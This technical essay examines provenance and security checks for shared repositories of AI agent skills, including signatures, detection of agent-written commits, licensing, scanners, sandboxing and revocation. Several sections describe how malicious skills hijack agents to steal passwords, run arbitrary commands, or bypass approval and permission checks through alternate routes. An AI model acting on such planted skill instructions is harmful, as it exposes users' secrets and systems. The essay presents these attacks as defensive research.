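| Signature | The file is unaltered since someone with A's key signed it | Whether the signer wrote it |
| in-toto attestations | The published file is the one that went through testing | Whether the tests were any good |
| SLSA build provenance | Which platform built it, from which source | Whether the source is sound |
| Entry in Rekor | The signature is on public record | Whether the signer is honest |

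None of this evidence shows that the code is correct, or that its author didn't imitate a bad example. D could sign its function and publish flawless attestations, and the function could still read 4 March as 3 April. SLSA lists code quality and deliberately malicious producers among the things it doesn't cover. The attacker who copied Paperclip into a lookalike GitHub organisation could have validly signed every harmful skill, and only someone who knew whose signature to expect could have detected the fake from the signature.

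SLSA advises people to trust code rather than individuals, since individuals make mistakes and lose passwords. Thompson gave nearly the opposite advice, and his corrupted compiler is a good reason not to rely completely on SLSA's. A well-protected build platform that used his compiler would produce accurate provenance for a corrupted program. SLSA assesses an artifact separately from its dependencies, so a user would have to check the compiler too.

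Build provenance is also less useful for a skill that consists only of instructions, because the agent reads the same file the author wrote, with no build step in between. SLSA's newer source track, which covers the history of changes to source files, fits this case better, but that history usually starts when someone saves a version. *EVM-Anchored Provenance for AI-Assisted Code Evolution* (2026) points out that in-toto, SLSA and Rekor deal with build and release steps and don't capture the small changes an agent makes while it works.

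Proving which model wrote something is harder still. Anthropic and Google attach signatures to parts of their models' output, but *Beyond Training* (2026) explains that only the provider can use these signatures to check the output when it comes back. If A's record names a particular model, A's signature proves only that A made the claim.

### Working backwards from the files

When nobody kept a record, people have to infer the source from the files and their history. Seddik tested this on 1,534 folders in which an installation tool had recorded a skill's source and date. The date reconstructed from the project's history was within a week of the recorded date in 94.6% of cases. In 99.1% of cases, the recorded source had held the skill earlier, but Seddik's method named it as the source in only 26.7%.

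In roughly 1,100 folders, the recorded source was among the earlier holders, but the method selected a different one, usually a catalogue that held more of the batch. Suppose C installs A's skill directly from A and adds nine others from elsewhere in the same commit. If a catalogue already held all ten, the method selects the catalogue rather than A.

A better rule might find more of the recorded sources, but identical files don't show which holder C installed from. Even a perfect match with the installer's record wouldn't identify the author, because C may have installed from a place that also held a copy.

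The dates are more reliable, but the 94.6% may not apply to all skills, because folders with installation records may have tidier histories than folders that people copied by hand. Git, the system that stores most projects' histories, also lets people set false dates on their commits, though Seddik's use of repository creation dates reduces this problem.

### Why imitation is harder to trace

An exact copy has the same hash as the original, and an edited copy usually shares long passages with it. D's function matches A's in neither way, because D wrote new code. The only remaining evidence is its behaviour, such as reading the day first, but many programmers would write that without having seen A's code.

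Unusual mistakes are much better evidence of imitation than common ones. Suppose there is a 10% chance, before anyone looks at the code, that D imitated A, and that an imitation always repeats A's faults. If 30% of independently written date functions also read the day first, finding that fault in D's function raises the chance of imitation to only 27%. If A's function also had a quirk that one independent function in 1,000 shares, finding that quirk in D's function would raise the chance to 99%. But agents running the same model may invent the same quirk separately, which weakens this evidence.

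The search results and files that D had open while writing would be better evidence, but they disappear when the session ends unless someone saves them.

*SkillCODER* (2026) addresses the narrower problem of tracing a leaked skill to the buyer who received that copy. It proposes that sellers watermark the skills they sell. The watermark would not show which earlier entries a skill's author had used.

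### Did an agent write it?

A simpler question is whether a person or an agent wrote a change. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) lists several ways that agents mark their commits, though some agents leave no mark. Most often, a line in the commit message names the agent as co-author. Less often, the agent appears as the author, or the message includes a line such as "Generated by: Claude".

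Whether an agent leaves a mark, and what the mark says, depends heavily on settings. *Agent or Human?* (Horikawa, Li and colleagues, 2026) notes that Claude Code lets users replace its mark with any text and that Cursor lets them switch it off. Microsoft's Visual Studio Code changed its default for crediting Copilot in three consecutive releases.

*Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026) describes a project in which agents turned a mathematical proof into code that a computer can check, and shows how misleading Git's authorship records can be. All 2,778 commits came from language-model sessions, but only 788 (28.4%) had an agent's account name or a co-author line. Git credited the other 1,990 to people. Nobody had tried to hide the agents' work; the early sessions ran on developers' own computers and used the Git login already there.

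It can be impossible to settle a dispute over whether AI wrote a piece of code by looking at the files. Horikawa and colleagues describe a proposed change to a media player that touched 95 files and added 8,770 lines. The maintainer rejected it as probably AI-generated, and the contributor replied that they had used AI only for autocompletion. The commits had no marks identifying an AI agent, so they couldn't show who was right.

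Marking code as an agent's can also overstate the agent's contribution. In one study that Horikawa and colleagues cite, 45.1% of accepted proposals from Claude Code went through further changes, so the final text isn't necessarily the agent's alone.

### Detecting agents without labels

Horikawa and colleagues tested whether software can recognise agent-written commits after someone removes the marks that identify them. They collected 7.8 million commits from 1,226 open-source projects and trained detectors on commits by five agents. The best detector in the full test rated a random agent commit as more likely to be agent-written than a random human commit 85.9% of the time.

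Only about a third of the commits the detector flags would come from agents, because only 5.9% of the commits had agent marks. Among 1,000 commits, 59 of them from agents, it would correctly flag about 29 and wrongly flag about 59 human ones.

The true figure may be somewhat better, because "human" here means only that a commit has no recognised agent mark. Agents probably wrote some of those commits. If most of the commits in the mathematics project could look human, some of the detector's apparent mistakes may be correct.

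A bigger problem is that the detector relied mostly on the length of the commit message and the size of the change. Claude Code's typical commit message had 73 words, compared with 10 for a person's. When Horikawa and colleagues compared commits of similar size from the same project and month, the detector ranked Claude Code's commits above human ones only 60% of the time, where guessing would score 50%. An agent that wrote shorter messages would be much harder to detect.

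Detectors also did badly on agents they hadn't seen in training. The best detector scored 52.4% on Claude Code, close to guessing, when it was trained without any of that agent's commits. One detector's score on Copilot fell from 83% to 61% within ten months, as fewer of Copilot's commits carried a standard template.

*AgenTag* (2026) tries to recognise agents by their habits in proposed changes, which usually contain more text than a single commit. It can learn to recognise a new agent from a few labelled examples, which could help with new tools, but someone still has to supply correct labels. None of these studies tested skills, where a commit may add just one text file and give a detector less evidence.

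### Names, models and responsibility

Knowing that an agent wrote an entry doesn't tell you which agent wrote it. *AI Identity* (2026) separates the provenance of an agent (its model, training data and operator) from the provenance of what it produces. A repository needs both, because an agent can keep its name while its model, training data and operator all change.

Suppose agent A's operator switches it to a new model. A's name, key and history of good entries stay the same, so the new model's first entry would be trusted because of entries it didn't write. A record that includes the model's exact version avoids this, but the version can easily be missing. One example in *Agent Trace* identifies a Claude model by its release date, while another gives only "gpt-4o", a name that OpenAI used for several successive versions.

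One operator can also run many agents. If 20 agents share one key, nobody can tell which of them wrote a bad entry. If each agent has its own key but the operator isn't recorded, 20 approvals from one company look like 20 independent opinions. Recording both the agent and its operator solves both problems when operators are honest, but a dishonest operator can still invent fake identities, known as Sybils.

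Responsibility has to rest with a person or an organisation, since nobody can sue a program or ask it to answer complaints. The operator is the obvious candidate, but a contributor who publishes a skill under their own name may not have read it, and a company that installs it has chosen to rely on it. Provenance can show who did what, but not who should pay for an error such as a wrong invoice.

Somebody also has to maintain an entry after its author moves on. GW OSPO gives the example of a skill that prepares research budgets using a university's current rates and funding agencies' salary caps. When the rates change, the skill will keep producing budgets that look correct but use last year's figures. The essay therefore recommends naming a maintainer and setting a review schedule when a skill is published.

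Careful publishers already record some provenance. *Scientific Agent Skills* (2026) describes a library of 163 skills, all with version numbers. Of these, 131 credit the library's own authors, 24 credit outside contributors, four come from another repository, and only four name no author. Even when a skill names a person, an agent may have written it.

### How copying loses licences

A licence sets out what others may do with a piece of code. Permissive licences usually require only credit, while copyleft licences require anyone who distributes a modified version to use the same licence. If there is no licence, the owner normally keeps all rights under copyright law, even when the code is publicly visible.

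A skill can lose its licence when people reuse it. In the library of 163 skills, four have no licence of their own and rely on the one that covers the whole repository, so someone who copies just one of those folders gets the instructions without the licence terms. Gao and colleagues studied how projects adapt registry skills and found that some people remove the terms themselves.

Jahanshahi, Vasilescu and Mockus (2026), in *Ensuring Open Source Integrity*, searched across open-source software for pairs of projects with different owners in which one had copied at least ten files from the other. In 39.4% of these pairs, the projects' licences created a high risk of breaking licence terms. The most common risky combination was two projects with no licence.

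These violations are only potential, because the study looked for separate licence files, so it could miss terms stated elsewhere, and it applied a project's licence to all its contents. Its licence data is from March 2024, before the SKILL.md format existed, so it can't give a rate for skills. But skills can lose their licence terms in the same way, because people copy the files and nothing requires them to copy the terms.

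Ordinary tools would catch very little of this. Jahanshahi and colleagues checked a sample of the high-risk pairs and found that 2.43% had a declared dependency, the kind of link that a package manager records.

A licence may not cover an imitation such as D's function. Copyright generally protects how a program is written, not the idea behind it, so new code that follows the same method may not infringe. It is also unsettled who, if anyone, owns code that an agent wrote with little human input. *Agent Trace* leaves out ownership by design. A record of what D read would help a court decide whether its function infringes, which may give some operators a reason not to keep one.

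### What full records cost

A complete record of what A read would include its customers' invoices. A link to the conversation could reveal passwords, business plans or anything else the operator typed. Studies of provenance also leave information out for this reason. Destefanis and colleagues replaced account names with codes and removed email addresses from the messages they published. Seddik stored no names, email addresses or commit messages.

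Storing a hash instead of the material helps, because the hash can later prove which file the agent read without revealing the contents. But a hash doesn't protect contents that are easy to guess. If a record contains the plain hash of a date from this century, anyone can hash all 36,525 possible dates and see which one matches.

Storage is probably the smaller problem, though the cost depends on how much people keep, which *Agent Trace* leaves open. If a full session log takes five megabytes and a short record takes five kilobytes, 100,000 entries need 500 gigabytes as logs or half a gigabyte as records. A large company could easily afford either, but it also has to protect any logs it stores and may have to hand them over in a lawsuit.

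One compromise is to publish the short record with a hash of the full log and keep the log private. In a dispute, the operator can produce the log, and anyone with access can check that it matches the hash. This works only if the operator still has the log and is willing to show it.

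## Which checks keep a shared repository trustworthy?

A shared repository needs several checks to stay trustworthy, because each one misses faults that another can catch. Checks can happen when an entry is added, installed, changed or withdrawn, and while it runs. The table shows what they could do about A's original date function, which reads every date day first, and about a skill that steals passwords.

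| Point | Main check | Day-first dates | Stolen passwords | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admission | Scans and tests | Only a test with month-first dates finds the fault | Scans often find the theft | False alarms |
| Installation | Comparing the file with a checked version | No help | Helps if the skill turned harmful after the check | Keeping the records |
| Execution | Limits on files and network | No help | Can prevent the theft | Interruptions and blocked work |
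| Update | Staged release | Helps if an early user notices | Limits the number of victims | Slower fixes |
| Revocation | Withdrawing the entry | Stops new installs, but misses C's copy and D's imitation | Stops new installs, but can't recover the passwords | Broken programs |

### What scanners catch at admission

A scanner looks for signs of malicious behaviour in an entry. Some apply fixed rules, and others have a language model read the files. *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (Yang, Ying and colleagues, 2026) tested six scanners on 886 malicious and 591 harmless skills. Some of the skills came from public registries and researchers built the rest. The study doesn't separate human-written skills from agent-written ones. The table shows each scanner with the language model that gave it the best overall result.

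| Scanner | Malicious skills missed | Harmless skills flagged | Seconds per skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| ClawHub's own rules | 92.6% | 0% | 0.05 |
| skillscan-security (rules) | 14.9% | 50.4% | 25 |
| AI-Infra-Guard (Tencent) with GPT-5.4 | 13.9% | 8.5% | 110 |
| SkillSpector (NVIDIA) with GPT-5.4 | 5.8% | 22.2% | 21 |
| skill-scanner (Cisco) with Qwen3.6 | 4.9% | 17.8% | 69 |
| skill-vetter with Qwen3.6 | 7.0% | 6.3% | 78 |

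Skill-vetter had the best balance, but none of the registries in the study uses it. Of the scanners they do use, Cisco's did best overall.

Even low rates of false alarms cause a lot of work when malicious skills are rare. Suppose 160 of 100,000 skills are malicious, the share the largest audit found. Skill-vetter would catch about 149 of them and flag about 6,300 harmless skills, so only one flagged skill in 43 would be malicious. Cisco's scanner would catch three more but flag about 17,800 harmless skills in total. If a person spent ten minutes on each flagged skill, catching those three would take about 1,900 more hours. ClawHub's own rules would cause little or no extra work but catch only 12 of the 160.

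False alarms may be more common in practice. Yang and colleagues collected SkillSpector's results for 84,560 skills on ClawHub, and it recommended against installing 45.8% of them. The highest estimate of malicious skills on ClawHub was about 17%, so most of these warnings were probably about something other than malice. Users may stop reading warnings if they appear on nearly half of all skills.

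In the test, over a third of the findings behind false alarms concerned access to passwords, settings or local data, which many skills need. One skill for making phone calls was blocked for sending its access key to the service that issued it. The scanners that used a language model also missed some harmful skills. In 64% to 90% of these misses, depending on the scanner, they had detected the harmful part but rated its risk too low or dismissed it.

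A scanner can also do well on one set of skills and badly on another. Skill-vetter with Qwen3.6 missed 7.0% of malicious skills in the main test, but about 109 of 154 (71%) on a newer benchmark. Yang and colleagues revised Skill-vetter's instructions, which helped the other two models they tried, but with Qwen3.6, misses on that benchmark rose to 114. Skills that disguise their purpose can also pass scanners.

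Repeating a scan can change the result. When Yang and colleagues ran each scanner three times with the same model, AI-Infra-Guard's verdict changed for 64.3% of the skills in one collection from public registries. Cisco's scanner changed its verdict for 16.3% of them. One clean scan is therefore weak evidence that a skill is safe.

Using a more expensive model doesn't necessarily make a check better. Running skill-vetter on 100,000 skills would cost about $116 with Qwen3.6 and about $50,600 with GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4 missed slightly fewer malicious skills (5.4%) but flagged 30.8% of the harmless ones.

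### How far scanners disagree

If scanners find different problems, a registry can catch more by combining them. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) compared three scanners on 67,453 skills public on ClawHub at the end of May, again without separating human and agent authors. VirusTotal runs files through about 70 antivirus engines, a static analyser looks for risky patterns in code and text, and SkillSpector also assesses what the instructions direct an agent to do.

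Any two of the three scanners shared at most 10.4% of their combined flags. Only 0.69% of skills were flagged by all three, and 81.9% of the flagged skills were flagged by just one.

The 10.4% overlap between SkillSpector and the static analyser overstates their disagreement, because SkillSpector flagged 32,856 skills and the static analyser flagged only 4,434. Even if SkillSpector had flagged every skill that the static analyser did, the overlap would have been only 13.5%, and it flagged 79% of them. VirusTotal and the static analyser are a better comparison because they flagged similar numbers of skills. They shared only 6.5% of their combined flags, which shows real disagreement about which skills to flag.

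Of the 206 skills that ClawHub's final verdict labeled "malicious", VirusTotal had flagged 150 and SkillSpector only 14, while 50 had no flag from any of the three scanners. Koc and colleagues conclude that the scanners detect different kinds of risk, so a registry needs several layers of checks.

The conclusion is reasonable, but these figures support it only weakly. The verdicts came from a language model that had seen the scanners' results, so a VirusTotal flag may have influenced the verdict it appears to predict. Yang and colleagues tested SkillSpector on malicious skills that researchers had built or checked by hand, and it found 69% to 94% of them when it used a language model. Koc and colleagues also work for OpenClaw, which runs the registry, and NVIDIA, which makes SkillSpector.

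### What a mathematical guarantee covers

SkillFortify, the tool with the trust score, also analyses a skill's code and instructions. Bhardwaj tested it on 540 skills generated by a program, half of them malicious. It flagged 250 of the 270 malicious skills and none of the harmless ones, so its precision (the share of flagged skills that are malicious) was 100% and its recall (the share of malicious skills that it flagged) was 92.59%. The F1 score combines the two:

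2 × 1 × 0.9259 / (1 + 0.9259) = 96.15%.

This score probably overstates how well the tool would do on a public registry. Bhardwaj created both the tool and the benchmark, and acknowledges that real skills would be a harder test because they often run commands and use the network for good reasons. Twelve of the 20 misses involved deceptive names, which a scanner can detect only by comparing them with other names. The tool is fast, and scanned all 540 skills in 0.29 seconds.

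SkillFortify's guarantee is about access. For each of eight kinds of resource, such as files and the network, the tool compares the access a skill seems to need with the access it declares. A web address in the instructions, for example, implies that the skill needs at least read access to the network, so A's date function would fail the check if it contained a web address but declared no network access.

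Bhardwaj proves that a skill with no violations can't exceed its declared access, as long as the analysis models that kind of behaviour. The proof doesn't cover commands that a skill puts together while it runs. It also doesn't show that the declared access is harmless, since a skill that declares access to files and the network could still misuse both.

Another part of the analysis looked for signs of information flowing to untrusted addresses. Bhardwaj had expected it to add detections but reports that all 44 of its findings were on skills that simpler pattern matching had already caught. The result doesn't show whether the technique or the benchmark was at fault.

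These scanners would probably all miss A's day-first dates, which show up only when the function runs on suitable invoices. According to Koc and colleagues, the most accurate way to assess a skill's risks is to run it in isolation and watch what it does, but this takes too many resources to do easily for a whole registry. SkillClaw's nightly validation takes the same approach with a much smaller library.

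### Installing the version somebody checked

A good result at admission helps B only if B installs the version that was checked. Pinning an entry means requesting one exact version of it. A lockfile lists the exact version and hash of every entry in a project, including those that other entries depend on. The installer checks each file it receives against the hash listed in Bhardwaj's lockfile.

Locking skills by hash would have helped against the Paperclip lookalikes on skills.sh, but only for projects that locked them while they were still clean. A project that first locked them a day after they turned harmful would have kept installing the harmful version, and the hash would have matched every time.

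The installer can also refuse entries that request too much access. SkillFortify lets an organisation list what it allows and looks for a combination of versions that stays within those limits. The search is fast, taking 27 milliseconds for 1,000 artificial skills, but someone has to decide what to allow, and skills have to declare what access they need. According to Bhardwaj, OpenClaw didn't require such declarations in February 2026.

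### Limits while an entry runs

Limiting what code can access when it runs can prevent harm even when every earlier check has failed. A's date function receives some text and returns a date, so it needs no access to files or the network. If B runs it in a sandbox, an isolated environment without access to either, a harmful version can't read B's passwords or send them anywhere. When one entry calls another, the second should have no more access than the first. Bhardwaj has designed a sandbox along these lines for skills but hasn't built it.

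A skill made of written instructions is harder to limit, because the agent follows them with its own permissions. An agent that reads invoices and then emails the accountant needs access to both files and the network, and a harmful instruction could use either.

In *Can Agents Trust Their Skills?*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for this problem in 11 open-source agent frameworks (harnesses), including OpenClaw. Their tool, TrustProbe, found 1,566 routes in the source code through which a skill's text might influence a sensitive operation, such as running a command. A language model wrote test skills for these routes, each with a unique marker. The researchers counted a vulnerability only if the marker reached the operation and they could confirm a harmful effect, such as reading a file of fake secrets.

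The researchers found 104 vulnerabilities, at least one in every framework. Of these, 49 let a skill run commands of its author's choice, 27 exposed files and 22 let a skill change files. When they put the same instructions in an ordinary message to the agent, only 33 of the 104 worked. This suggests that frameworks give installed skills extra authority, for example by telling the agent to follow them. But some of the drop may be due to chance, because agents don't behave the same way every time and all 104 had already worked once as skills.

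The main test used permissive settings and a single model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Eight frameworks, which had 89 of the vulnerabilities, let users tighten the approval settings. With the strictest usable settings, 31 of the 89 could still be exploited, either because the agent reached the operation by a route that skipped the approval check or because the approval rules didn't cover that operation.

Many harmless skills depend on the routes behind the 104 vulnerabilities. In tests of 633 real skills, about a quarter of the runs used one of these routes, which doesn't mean the skills were malicious. Blocking the routes completely would break useful skills, so a framework has to judge what a skill is doing with them.

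A framework could use a skill's origin to decide what the skill may do. For example, it could stop a newly downloaded skill from reading passwords while allowing a skill that the agent wrote itself to read them. However, Wang and colleagues found that when frameworks consider a skill's origin, they use it only to grant permission, not to refuse it. OpenClaw has a setting that lets programs inside an installed skill run without the user's approval. This treats installation as proof of safety, though the agent may have read only the skill's description.

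Code from well-known authors needs to be checked too. One skill in Koc and colleagues' data controls a Roku streaming player and comes from a known OpenClaw maintainer. ClawHub rated it suspicious because it could also take commands through channels it didn't properly disclose. Koc and colleagues regard this as poor disclosure rather than malice.

A skill can also list tools that the agent may use without asking the user, in an experimental field that Xia and colleagues describe. In one example from Claude Code's documentation, a skill for saving code changes gets three Git commands approved in advance for a single turn. This interrupts the user less often, but the skill's author writes the list, so a framework should treat it as a request.

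A permission rule is useful only if it covers every route to the same action. When Xia and colleagues applied their reference design to two agent systems, they found that an agent could get around the rules for file tools by using the command line. Wang and colleagues recommend putting checks at the points that all routes share, and tracking which skill an instruction came from until the agent acts on it.

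### Updates in stages

Pinning protects B from harmful updates but also delays useful fixes. The table compares three ways for B to use A's date function.

| What B uses | If A publishes a harmful version | If A publishes a fix |
|---|---|---|
| The latest version | B gets it straight away | B gets it straight away |
| A reference to a pinned version | B is safe until someone approves the update | B keeps the fault until then, but a tool can point out the fix |
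| A copy | B is safe unless someone copies the change | B may never hear about it |

A pinned reference is usually the best compromise, provided somebody reviews the updates. If a project has 50 pinned entries and each changes once a month, reviewing the 600 updates a year takes 100 hours at ten minutes each. Approving them unread gives up most of the protection.

A staged release gives a new version to a small share of users first. If a fault affects 2% of uses, the chance that it shows up at least once in *n* independent uses is

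1 − 0.98^*n*.

A fault that affects 2% of runs has a 64% chance of appearing at least once in 50 uses and a 95% chance in 150. Suppose an entry runs 10,000 times a day and 5% of those runs get the new version. The first 150 uses take about seven hours, and the fault affects about ten runs a day instead of the 200 it would affect if every run got the new version.

This works only if someone notices the fault. Users can easily notice an error message but may miss a wrong date. If they notice only one failure in ten, the chance that anyone has noticed the fault after 150 uses is 26%, and it takes about 1,500 uses to reach 95%.

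The first users also need to resemble the rest, since the day-first fault would never appear in a group with only British suppliers. Choosing them at random helps when an entry is popular. An entry that runs ten times a week would take 15 weeks to reach 150 uses even if everyone had the new version, so testing it on chosen examples makes more sense.

If the new version turns out to be faulty, the repository can roll back to the previous one, provided it kept that version and has evidence that it worked. Rollback is quick, but it doesn't correct invoices the agent has already processed, and it brings back any faults the update had fixed. If A's new version reads American dates but breaks B's program, rolling back gets B's program running again but without the ability to read those dates.

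### Withdrawing an entry

Revocation means withdrawing an entry so that agents stop using it and anything derived from it. Removing the entry from a registry's listings doesn't stop installed versions from working, so each agent would also have to check a list of withdrawn entries before running anything. The list has to reach agents quickly, and somebody has to decide what an agent should do when it can't get the list.

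SkillFortify can help find the affected programs by tracing declared dependencies backwards from the faulty version to everything that relies on it. It would find B's program if B had declared the dependency, but finding C's edited copy and D's imitation would require records of their parent entries.

A false alarm at admission delays one publication, while wrongly withdrawing a popular skill can break thousands of programs at once. A registry could therefore reasonably hold back a new skill because of a single scanner's warning, but it should require stronger evidence, and usually a person's judgement, before it disables a skill that people already use. If the skill is stealing passwords, though, waiting a week for certainty could be worse than breaking some programs, so a temporary suspension may be the best option.

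### Open, curated and closed repositories

An open repository accepts entries from almost anyone, a curated one includes only entries that reviewers choose, and a closed one accepts entries only from a known group, such as a company's own agents.

Several open registries now scan skills automatically. Yang and colleagues list the following security checks.

| Registry | Security checks |
|---|---|
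| ClawHub | Its own rules, SkillSpector and AI-Infra-Guard |
| SkillMD | Its own review, Cisco's skill-scanner and SkillSpector |
| skills.sh | Gen Agent Trust Hub, Snyk Agent Scan and Socket |
| SkillsMP | None |
| skills.rest | None |

Registries that scan skills show users the results and may also mark a suspicious skill or make it harder to find. They don't necessarily block everything the scanner flags.

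ClawHub has become stricter since the attacks early in 2026. In February it required no formal review or signature, according to Bhardwaj. By the time of Koc and colleagues' study, it scanned each new skill and ran an automated evaluation before listing it in the catalogue, and gave it a card summarising the findings. ClawHub had proposed but not introduced skill signing. It also refuses some skills that pose no obvious danger to the person installing them, such as one that promoted ways around websites' protections against bots.

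Openness has advantages. An agent with an unusual problem, such as processing invoices from a small American supplier, can publish a solution that no curator would have thought to ask for. Outsiders can also check an open repository. Koi could audit every skill on ClawHub because they were all public, and Yang and colleagues could measure how little ClawHub's rules catch because OpenClaw had published the code. They couldn't examine the three scanners on skills.sh in the same way, because those run only as remote services. Attackers can read published rules too, but ClawHub now knows its rules are weak and has a reason to improve them.

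Curation can raise the average quality, but it requires a lot of work. Spending half an hour reviewing each of the 67,453 skills in Koc and colleagues' data would take one person about 34,000 hours, or 19 years of full-time work. A curated collection therefore has to be much smaller than ClawHub, or its reviewers have to rely heavily on scanners. Curation also gives curators power over whose work gets seen, and a new contributor may wait a long time for a review.

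A closed repository makes some checks much easier. A company knows who runs each agent, can require the same records from all of them, and can withdraw an entry from every machine. It can also quarantine agents' new entries until someone reviews them, as *EVOMAL* proposes. But fewer people look for faults, and the agents may all miss the same ones.

A repository could combine these approaches by letting anyone publish but giving new entries very little access until a reviewer or a good record of use justifies more. This would suit A's date function well, since it never needs access to files or the network. It would work much less well for a skill that deploys software, which can't do its job without broad access, so reviewers' time is best spent on skills like that.
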